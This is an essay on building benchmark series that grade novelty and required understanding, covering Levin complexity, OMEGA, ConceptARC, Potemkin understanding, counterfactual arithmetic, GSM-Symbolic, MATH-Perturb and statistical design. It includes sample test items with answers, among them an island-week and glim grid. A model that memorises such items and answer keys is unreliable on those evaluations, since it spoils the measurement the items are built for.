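A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and seven disks take 127. Like the ten additions marked as a single item, a taller tower takes more work but requires no new idea. A series running from three disks to seven would mostly measure whether the solver can keep track of where it is in a long sequence of moves.

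Rule counts can also overstate how much understanding a puzzle requires. A puzzle with three separate progressions counts as three rules, but a solver who has understood the first progression learns little from the others. It would be better to keep the number of rules fixed and vary their kind.

The team also wrote two computer programs to solve the puzzles, one performing like the median student and the other like one of the best. The better program could find more abstract relations and manage more goals at once. Psychologists may reasonably count both abilities as intelligence, but only finding the relations is part of required understanding.

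### The shortest efficient explanation

José Hernández-Orallo proposed a more general measure in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2000). His C-tests ask people or machines to continue series of letters, which he graded by a quantity due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a series *x*, Levin's complexity is:

*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value of [length of *p* + log₂(running time of *p*)] over all programs *p* that print *x*

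Program length is measured in bits and running time in steps. A short program that runs quickly is a good explanation of the series. For a harder series, the best explanation is longer, takes more steps to run, or both.

In a toy programming language, every instruction takes 4 bits and every letter or jump size takes 5. One program for a, d, g, j, m, p, s, v lists the eight letters directly. Its one instruction and eight letters take 44 bits, and it runs for 8 steps. Adding log₂ 8 = 3 for the steps gives a total of 47.

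Another program starts at *a*, prints the letter, moves forward three places and repeats. Its three instructions take 12 bits, and the starting letter and the jump take 10. It runs for 24 steps, which adds about 4.6, so the total is about 26.6. This is much lower than the total for quoting the letters, and the program also predicts the next letter, *y*.

The series b, z, d, y, f, x, h, w alternates between two others, one going forward by two letters and one going back by one, so the next letter is *j*. A program for it needs five instructions, two starting letters and two jumps, or 40 bits. It runs for 20 steps, which brings the total to 44.3 bits. If no program has a lower total, this series is nearly 18 bits harder than the first.

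The logarithm means that doubling the running time adds only 1 to the total, and running a thousand times longer adds about 10. Ideas therefore add much more to the total than repetition does, a distinction that a count of rules misses.

*Kt* also avoids the main problem with Chollet's formula, which is that it can't be computed. A program that prints the series verbatim sets an upper limit on *Kt*. Only a finite number of programs could have a lower value, and each would have to finish within a known time, so a computer could try them all. For a long series, this would take far too long to be practical.

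Hernández-Orallo wanted the best explanation to beat its rivals clearly, because otherwise a solver who continued the series differently might fairly complain. After only a, d, g, j, the toy rule scores 25.6 and quoting the letters scores 26 (lower is better), so four letters barely favour the rule.

The most serious objection is that a series' measured complexity depends on the language used to describe it. The series q, w, e, r, t, y is trivial for anyone who can picture a keyboard, but in the toy language it has to be written out letter by letter. Changing the language changes the complexity of every series by at most a fixed amount, but for series this short that amount can be larger than the differences between levels. People and models begin with different concepts, so the same series can require more understanding from one than from the other.

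In a C-test, the evidence of understanding is finding the simplest explanation. But a program that tried every short rule in order of complexity would do very well, and most people would hesitate to say it understood anything.

### Extending, combining and replacing a method

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, grade mathematics problems by how far they go beyond a method that a model has just practised. The benchmark generates its problems from 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Its three grades follow the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity:

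- **Exploratory:** a harder instance of the same problem. The model practises counting rectangles in an octagon and then has to count them in a dodecagon.
- **Compositional:** a combination of methods. The model practises finding common factors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative:** a new method, because the practised one fails or becomes impractical.

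A counting problem illustrates the transformative grade. The model has to work out how many five-letter words it can make from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s. It can group the words by their number of *c*'s, then add the 40 with three, the 60 with two and the 30 with one to get 130.

In the test, words have *n* letters and there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows with *n*, but a shortcut avoids working through them. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three made of a single repeated letter need more copies than are available. The number of possible words is therefore 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when *n* is 5.

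Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems for each grade. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They then tested the model on new problems of the kind it had practised and on problems that went beyond that kind. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Grade and subject | Gain on practised kind | Gain beyond it |
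|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | 61 | 53 |
| Exploratory, geometry | 31 | 8 |
| Compositional, most pairs of skills | Large for many skills, nearly 70 for polygon rotation | Around 6 or less |
| Transformative, matrix rank | 56 | −30 |
| Transformative, most other settings | Substantial | Close to 0 |

The two most successful combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points. The one clear gain on the transformative grade was 10 points, but the model still used the old method and solved only the variants simple enough for it. Even on the exploratory grade, training did not always help. On common factors, the model scored 3 percent on level five both before and after training on levels one to four.

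This pattern fits the grading, since training helped less as the required step grew. But, as with the controlled splits, the model may have already learned a method in its earlier training. For example, counting everything and subtracting the bad cases is a standard textbook technique. Similarly, the model solved 70 percent of the supposedly transformative matrix-rank problems before it had practised. Training then made it worse at them, perhaps by tying it to the practised method.

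Success on the transformative grade would be evidence that the solver understands a problem well enough to abandon an unsuitable method. A psychologist would want to see the solver's working before accepting this, because a solver who already knew the better method could succeed without abandoning another one.

OMEGA has no human results either. Sun and colleagues contrast the model with people, who they say combine skills fluidly, but their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and Perelman is not representative of people in general.

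They also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on increasingly complex versions of the templates. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The more complex versions usually had larger numbers, grids or polygons, so the decline may be due more to the amount of work than to understanding. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, calculation took up about 65 percent of the working at the lowest level of complexity and less than 40 percent at the highest, where the model guessed more. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the Qwen model was already old, so these scores aren't a good guide to what models can do now.

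### Right answers from an unintended rule

The grades so far are based on the assumption that a correct answer came from the rule the designer had in mind. Arseny Moskvichev's team made this assumption easier to check in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Its puzzles use the format of Chollet's ARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids show a change and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The team wrote ten tasks for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with three test grids per task. A solver who has grasped a concept should be able to handle it in all its forms.

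In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 480 test grids and asked for the rule as well as the answer. They classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong. For the human results, they used answers and rules from the original study. The models in this comparison received each grid as rows of numbers and could run Python code.

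| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

In one task, the correct answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest. On a row coded 2, 5, 7, both rules give 5. If the row were 5, 2, 7, the middle colour would be 2, but Claude's rule would still give 5. Claude got the answer right because the two rules happened to give the same results on the demonstrations and the test grid.

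Whether such a rule is strange depends on what the solver sees. "Second smallest" is a simple idea to someone looking at numbers, as "middle" is to someone looking at a picture. C-tests have the same language problem. The people in the study saw coloured images and had no code numbers to sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had the numbers.

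About 19 percent of the human rules given with correct grids were also missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or wrong, the human share would have been about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the one in the table.

The rules that models state are also not fully reliable evidence. A model might reach an answer in one way and describe another, although the answer matched the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. When each model attempted a sample of tasks three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the cases.

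Scores can also understate a model's understanding. When o3 received the grids as images, it stated the intended rule 40.0 percent of the time but produced the correct grid only 29.2 percent of the time, so it evidently often found the rule but failed to apply it correctly.

More test grids per task would expose many accidental successes. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that supplies ten test grids per task, and uses it to make 1,600 new tasks for the same 16 concepts. The paper covers only open models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of tasks and all ten in 23 percent.

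Part of the difference comes from requiring ten successes, which lowers any score, just as the six tests per program did in EsoLang-Bench. A solver who knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete all ten in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent of tasks. No people took the new tasks, so it is unclear how often a careful person would make a mistake.

Performance also varied between concepts. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83 percent of the grids about centres and 33 percent of those about counting. The new counting tasks show the total as stripes across the grid, whereas the original tasks usually showed it as separate bars. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that this change made the tasks harder. If so, the low score may have little to do with how well the model understands numbers.

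### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this is justified. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and write *f*\* for the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set with this property:

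for every interpretation *f* that a person might hold, if *f* agrees with *f*\* on everything in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

Keystones can be short because people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about syllables reveals the mistake. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages.

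"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to recognise examples of it, write new ones within given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the definition.

Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.55 for recognising, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the recognition rate so that guessing would score 1, so the models were wrong about 28 percent of the time on that task. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, halves all three figures, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe the doubling only for recognition.

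The reply's main objection, which is stronger, is that students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them, so a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a related worry, that their tasks were too hard, with examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept wouldn't make. These examples don't answer the main objection, because the comparison should be with people who can *define* the concept, some of whom won't understand it.

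The reply's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI makes a related argument in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, that people have to understand something before they can write correctly about it. Both may be right, but someone still needs to test this by giving the same tasks to people who have just defined the concepts correctly.

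Another test in the paper depends less on a human comparison. A model writes an example of a concept and is later asked, in a separate conversation, whether the example fits the concept. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32 percent of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2 percent. Evidently, not all language models were often inconsistent in this way, even in early 2025.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought the idea to ARC puzzles and to newer models. For each of 400 public puzzles, a model has to use the same rule in five ways:

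1. write a program that carries it out
2. judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
3. make a new pair that follows it
4. repair a pair that breaks it
5. work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual way, and two open models solved 63 and 73 percent. The five models each passed all five uses on between 21 and 58 percent of the puzzles, and on between 1 and 8 percent of 50 new handmade puzzles.

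Requiring five successes lowers these scores too, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort to save money. The variation between runs is more informative. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles on one run and 188 on another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. If it either understood each puzzle's rule or didn't, the two sets should have overlapped much more.

Passing all five uses is better evidence of understanding than a single correct grid, since an unintended rule would probably fail at least one of them. No human reference group has met this standard. Team members checked only that the new puzzles could be solved in the usual way, and many people who find such puzzles easy couldn't write the program.

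### What a philosopher might still dispute

All four methods treat understanding as an ability. Gilbert Ryle defended a view of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. On his view, a student understands slant rhyme if they can use the idea correctly wherever it comes up. A student who recites the definition but can't find a slant rhyme in a poem hasn't understood it.

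In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of instructions for answering Chinese questions. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. If Searle is right, a model could pass every level of every graded series and understand nothing. Adding harder levels wouldn't answer his objection, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the answers.

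Researchers can examine a model's internal activations as well as its answers. Mondorf and colleagues measured which tasks Qwen3.5-27B represents similarly by comparing its activations after it read each task's demonstrations. They took one task, a second that shared some property with it and a third that didn't, and checked whether the first task's activations were closer to the second's than to the third's. By chance, this would happen half the time.

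In the model's middle layers, it happened 73.4 percent of the time when the shared property was the operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5 percent of the time when the property was one of the 16 concepts. Controlling for how alike the grids looked barely changed the result for operations. The model seems to group tasks more by what has to be done than by concepts like inside and outside.

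Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the model relies on this grouping when it answers. They suggest testing this by pushing the model's internal state for one task towards another group and checking whether its answer changes to match.

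## How to build a series that changes one thing at a time

Once a designer has chosen how to grade novelty or required understanding, the remaining job is to write items that differ in that property and in as little else as possible. This takes eight steps:

1. Choose a core task that the solvers can already do in its familiar form. A model that can't add in base 10 will fail in base 9 too, and the second failure adds no information.
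2. State which property the levels will grade, and list everything that should stay the same.
3. Generate the items in matched sets, so that every item at a high level has a twin at each lower one. A program suits this job because it can also work out the answers. For OMEGA, Sun and colleagues gave each template a measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix, and computed the answers to counting problems by listing every case.
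4. Keep the length, layout and type of answer the same at every level. If easy items ask for a word and hard ones for a six-digit number, the answer format may cause part of the fall.
5. Write a comprehension check for every changed convention. This is an easy question that tests whether the solver has grasped the change.
6. Pilot the items with a few people who had no part in writing them, and ask them to explain their answers.
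7. Fix the scoring before running any model. Decide which forms of an answer count as correct, what happens to refusals and cut-off answers, and how many attempts each solver gets. Researchers who decide these things after seeing the results can easily favour the outcome they expected.
8. Keep the items private, apart from a few samples. If the generator is public, developers can train on as many of its items as they like, so some templates should stay private too.

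### Changing a convention

Novelty is easier to change by itself than required understanding, because a designer can alter one convention of a familiar task. In the resulting *counterfactual variant*, the same reasoning still works but remembered answers are wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents variants of 11 tasks, including Python with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and chords on a retuned guitar.

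Addition in other number bases is the simplest of them. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 38 in base 9, we first add 5 and 8. That makes thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. In base 10 it would be 83. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has only memorised base-10 answers would get the base-9 one wrong.

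For each base, Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers. They kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so that a model that ignored the instruction couldn't be right by accident.

Their comprehension check asked for the number after a given one, such as 40 after 38 in base 9. Half of the 200 checks used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, which require carrying, and half used numbers ending in 0, where carrying would be a mistake. The table gives the percentages for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers told to think step by step when adding.

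| Base | Comprehension check | Addition | Addition after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 failed 10 percent of the checks in base 9. Even if every failed check also meant a wrong sum, this would account for only about 10 points of the 60-point gap between its base-10 and base-9 scores.

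GPT-3.5's results on programs show why the comprehension check is useful. The model's score for working out what programs return fell from 54.0 to 10.6 percent when lists were numbered from 1. But its score on the comprehension check also fell, from 94.1 to 25.9 percent, so it may not have reached the reasoning that the task was supposed to test.

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This is probably because bases 8 and 16 are common in computing and it had seen more of them. A designer who graded novelty by numerical distance would have wrongly put bases 9 and 11 at the first level after base 10.

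Sixteen worked examples removed all of the base-8 gap and about four-fifths of the base-9 gap, so GPT-4 could evidently do most of these sums once shown how. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. They didn't test people, but they guess that people might also do worse in an unfamiliar base when hurried, though not with ample time.

All of these models are from 2023, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the 11 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test, by Rao and colleagues, uses invented logical operators, and GPT-4o and o3-mini had almost no gap on chains of eight.

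Other recent work uses the word "counterfactual" for something else. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change to a program's conditions. They got fewer than half of the questions right when they also had to infer hidden conditions from what the program had already done, so the second kind of question requires more understanding. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) put open-ended what-if questions to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found all of them far from perfect. But those questions require long chains of consequences, so a low score could have many causes besides a changed premise. It is still an open question how well a current model would do at plain base-9 addition, but this would be easy to test.

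### Changing the numbers or the method

A designer can also leave the conventions alone and change the problem itself. The important distinction is whether the old method still works.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed only surface values. It turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics questions, into templates with slots for names and numbers. Conditions on the slots kept the answers sensible, for example by ensuring that divisions came out whole. Filling each template 50 times produced 50 sets of 100 questions, each containing one variant of every template.

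*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of change. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of problems from American high-school competitions. For each problem, they wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it doesn't. Both variants stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a different answer.

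In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 runs of three seats, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. There are 720 ordered choices, and 20 of them work, two for each run of seats, because the second presenter needs the middle seat and the other two can swap. The probability is therefore 1/36.

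Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this variant in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

| Source | Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | not tested |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | not tested |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | not tested |
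| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |

On both benchmarks, o1-mini lost about 16 points when the method changed and none when it stayed the same. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, lost 8 points when only the names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect contamination. The generated questions also have somewhat more three-digit answers than the originals, although the researchers found the models they checked could handle numbers of that size.

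The larger fall on the hard variants is difficult to interpret because novelty and difficulty rose together. The annotators had instructions to make these problems require harder skills as well as a new method, and they often did so by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for brute force. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard variants are more complex to solve.

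To separate them, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers and attributed 40 percent of them to the model carrying over the old method or assumptions. With only 20 answers, the true share could be from about 20 to 60 percent.

A better control would be a third set of problems that are as hard for people as the hard variants but don't resemble any well-known original. If models scored higher on this set than on the hard variants, that would show that the variants' resemblance to familiar problems misleads the models. All the models in the table are from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current models.

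### A grid of novelty and understanding

The island week described earlier can be extended into a design that varies novelty and required understanding separately. There are four levels of novelty. Each keeps the changes of the level before and adds one:

1. the ordinary week
2. a seven-day week with the invented names Dax, Wug, Fep, Lum, Zot, Kiv and Bem
3. an eight-day week, with Rop added at the end
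4. no week at all, but an imaginary object called a glim, which passes through eight phases with those names, one per tick.

There are three levels of required understanding, and each needs one more idea than the last:

1. *Order.* Days follow one another. The question asks which day it will be in 3 days.
2. *Cycle.* Whole weeks make no difference. The question asks about 80 days ahead, or 75 where the cycle has eight steps.
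3. *Coincidence.* Two repeating events next fall together after the lowest common multiple of their intervals.

Crossing them gives 12 cells. These are the four corners:

| | Order only | Order, cycle and coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | Today is Tuesday. Which day will it be in 3 days? | There is a market every 16 days and a fair every 20 days. Both are today, a Tuesday. On which day will they next fall together? |
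| Glim | A glim is in phase Wug. Which phase will it be in after 3 ticks? | A glim hums every 15 ticks and glows every 25 ticks. It is doing both now, in phase Wug. In which phase will it next do both at once? |

Both answers in the top row are Friday, and both in the bottom row are Zot. In the last item, the lowest common multiple of 15 and 25 is 75. Dividing 75 by 8 leaves a remainder of 3, so the answer is Zot, the third phase after Wug. A solver who multiplied 15 by 25 would get Dax, and one who assumed a cycle of seven would get Bem, so wrong answers help identify the solver's mistake.

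The 80 and 75 in the middle level are the numbers a solver has to find at the top level. The difference between the two levels therefore comes from finding the common multiple, since every later step is identical.

Every prompt, even for the ordinary week, starts by listing the names in order and stating that the list repeats. This keeps the prompts for unfamiliar items from being longer than the others. For levels three and four, the comprehension check is "What comes after Bem?" The right answer is Rop, but a solver still thinking of a seven-day week would say Dax.

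The coincidence questions are longer than the order questions. It would be safer to pad the order questions with sentences that contain no numbers, such as one about the island's harbour, than with the market and the fair, because irrelevant numbers add a separate difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by adding clauses that look relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. With such clauses, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 percent.

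### How many items

A model's score in a cell is only an estimate of how it would do on all possible items of that kind. If the true success rate is *p* and the cell has *n* independent items, the 95 percent interval is roughly:

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 50 percent accuracy, the confidence interval is about ±15 points with 40 items and about ±5 points with 400. A series with 40 items in each of the 12 cells would have 480 items, but the measured accuracy in any single cell could still be off by 15 points.

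Comparing two cells takes more. Suppose the true scores are 60 and 50 percent, and we want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent *power*) at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of items in each cell is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

For 12 cells, that makes 4,620 items. Matching items reduces this number, because a model that solves an item is more likely to solve its twin. If results on twins correlate at 0.5, about 193 pairs are enough.

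These figures assume independent items, which variants of one template are not. A model that doesn't understand common multiples will fail the market question whatever the intervals are, so a tenth variant adds little to the first nine. If each template has *m* variants and their results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* items are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The GSM-Symbolic results give an estimate of ρ. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1 percent, and its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation (roughly their typical distance from the average) of 2.99 points. If every template had been equally hard for the model, the standard deviation would have been about 4.07 points. The scores varied less because the model almost always solved some templates and almost never solved others. The two standard deviations give ρ = 1 − (2.99/4.07)² ≈ 0.46. The 5,000 questions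 therefore provide about as much information as 213 independent ones, and the interval around 79.1 percent is about ±5.5 points instead of ±1.1.

The effect is more serious in a small series. If the 40 items in a cell came from four templates with ten variants each, they would be equivalent to about eight independent items at the same ρ, and the interval would be ±35 points. Forty different templates with one variant each would be much better.

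Chance alone can also produce a wide spread between sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that Gemma's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, although only names and numbers had changed. Fifty draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points typically span about 13 points, and any solver that makes occasional mistakes on most templates would have a spread like this.

Researchers also dispute whether the fall from the original questions is real. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact and found that nearly all the falls were statistically significant. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original score is itself an estimate, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the falls aren't significant if it is treated as one.

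One could instead treat the originals as a fifty-first set. Gemma's 87 percent is then 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which would be unusual if only one model had been tested but is less unusual among 25. GPT-4o's score on the originals is almost exactly its average.

### Faults that spoil a series

Five faults can produce a fall that has nothing to do with the graded property.

| Fault | Check |
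|---|---|
| Some items are unsolvable | Have someone who didn't write the item solve it from the prompt alone |
| Some items have more than one reasonable answer | Have several people answer separately, and rewrite items on which careful solvers disagree |
| Unfamiliar words or numbers split into more tokens | Repeat the test with other names, matched for number of tokens |
| Higher levels have longer prompts | Add long versions of the easy items, padded with neutral text |
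| The new convention makes the task harder in itself | Test the changed step separately |

Research teams often look for unsolvable items by rechecking the ones that models fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Huang and colleagues reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from theirs. This method finds some bad items but misses errors in the answer key that the models also made, so corrections tend to raise scores. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct as well would remove this bias.

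Ambiguity is harder to notice, because the person who wrote the question knows what it means. In one item from GSM-Symbolic's test of irrelevant clauses, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3, and someone buys ten of each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, which is the difference for the food left after the donation. They were wrong on a literal reading, but people might also assume that the donation was mentioned for a reason. GSM-Symbolic reports no human results that would show whether they do.

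Generating the answers with a program doesn't prevent wording mistakes either. In the figure that introduces OMEGA, a question about rectangles in an octagon refers to the diagonals "of the dodecagon".

Tokenization matters because "Tuesday" is probably a single token, while an invented name may take two or three. A familiar rule under an invented name, like Rao and colleagues' ZENT, is another good check on the effect of tokenization.

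The last fault is the hardest to remove. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. The solver's method can also add steps. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes base-8 addition as converting to base 10, adding, and converting back, so a solver who uses this method does three operations instead of one.

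A new convention can also require a skill the designer didn't mean to test. Puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, for example, require counting along a list. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) found that GPT-4 did about as well as people on these puzzles once it could run code to count.

In the grid, the eight-day week could be harder just because dividing by 8 is harder than dividing by 7. Asking for the remainder when 75 is divided by 8 and when 80 is divided by 7, with no calendar in the question, tests this. If a solver does equally well on both kinds of division, the division can't explain a lower score on the eight-day week.

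## How scores become a curve and a crossing point

A solver's share of right answers at each level of a series gives one point on its performance curve. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to these points to estimate where it passes 50 percent and where it meets the human curve.

### The logistic curve

The usual choice is a logistic curve, which starts near 100 percent, falls fastest in the middle and flattens out near zero:

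success rate at level *x* = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*x* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the solver's ability. When *x* = *b*, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 1/2. The slope *s* sets how sharply the success rate falls from one level to the next. A model with ability 3 and slope 2 would score about 98, 88, 50, 12 and 2 percent on levels one to five.

The slope determines how quickly the odds of success fall as the level rises. At level 3, this model's odds are 1 to 1, and each further level divides them by e², or about 7.4. With a slope of 1, each level would divide them by about 2.7.

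A computer fits the curve by searching for the values of *b* and *s* that make the observed answers most probable. Ability can therefore be a fraction, even though every item's level is a whole number.

A fitted curve of this kind can only go down, so it would smooth away oddities such as GPT-4o doing worse on two operations than on three in Rao and colleagues' test. Researchers should publish the raw points along with the curve, because a bump like that is often the first sign that something other than the graded property is affecting the scores.

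### Difficulty estimated from the solvers

Instead of assigning levels in advance, researchers can estimate each item's difficulty from the results. Item response theory, a method from the psychology of testing, does this for all items and all solvers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

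Fuller versions give each item its own slope and allow for lucky guesses.

The estimated difficulties depend on who took the test. Suppose 90 out of 100 people correctly count the zeros in a grid, and 70 correctly add two long numbers, so counting is the easier item. Then 100 models take the same test, and 40 count correctly and 99 add correctly. The totals become 130 out of 200 for counting and 169 out of 200 for addition, which makes addition the easier item even though the items and the people are the same.

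The order of item difficulty changes because models and people find different things hard. It would stay the same if the new solvers were simply better at everything. Zhou and colleagues note that the population of AI models changes every year, while adult human populations are fairly stable. They cite two studies that looked for the basic abilities behind models' benchmark scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differ because the studies sampled different models.

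Standard item response theory also can't estimate the difficulty of an item that nobody has attempted. A series for comparing this year's models with next year's therefore needs another way to set its levels.

### ADeLe and its fixed levels

Zhou and colleagues built such levels for ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) reports that Nature published the work on 1 April 2026, but the figures below are mostly from the 2025 preprint. ADeLe rates each item's demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover atypicality and volume. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and is not a demand.

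Zhou and colleagues sampled up to 500 items from each of 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, then removed those that looked faulty or that two automatic graders couldn't agree on. They gave the remaining 16,108 items to 15 models, ranging from the very weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1.

Each of the 18 scales has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example items per level. To make a 3 on one scale comparable to a 3 on another, Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to the number of people one would have to ask to get a correct answer. An item's level is the lowest *l* for which a random group of 10^*l* people has at least a 95 percent chance of including someone who gets it right. Zhou and colleagues write "highest" rather than "lowest", but that definition doesn't work because any larger group also meets the condition.

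If a share *p* of people can solve an item, a group of *n* contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Read this way, the rule implies these shares:

| Level | Group size | Share of people who could solve the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | 100,000 or more | Under 0.03% |

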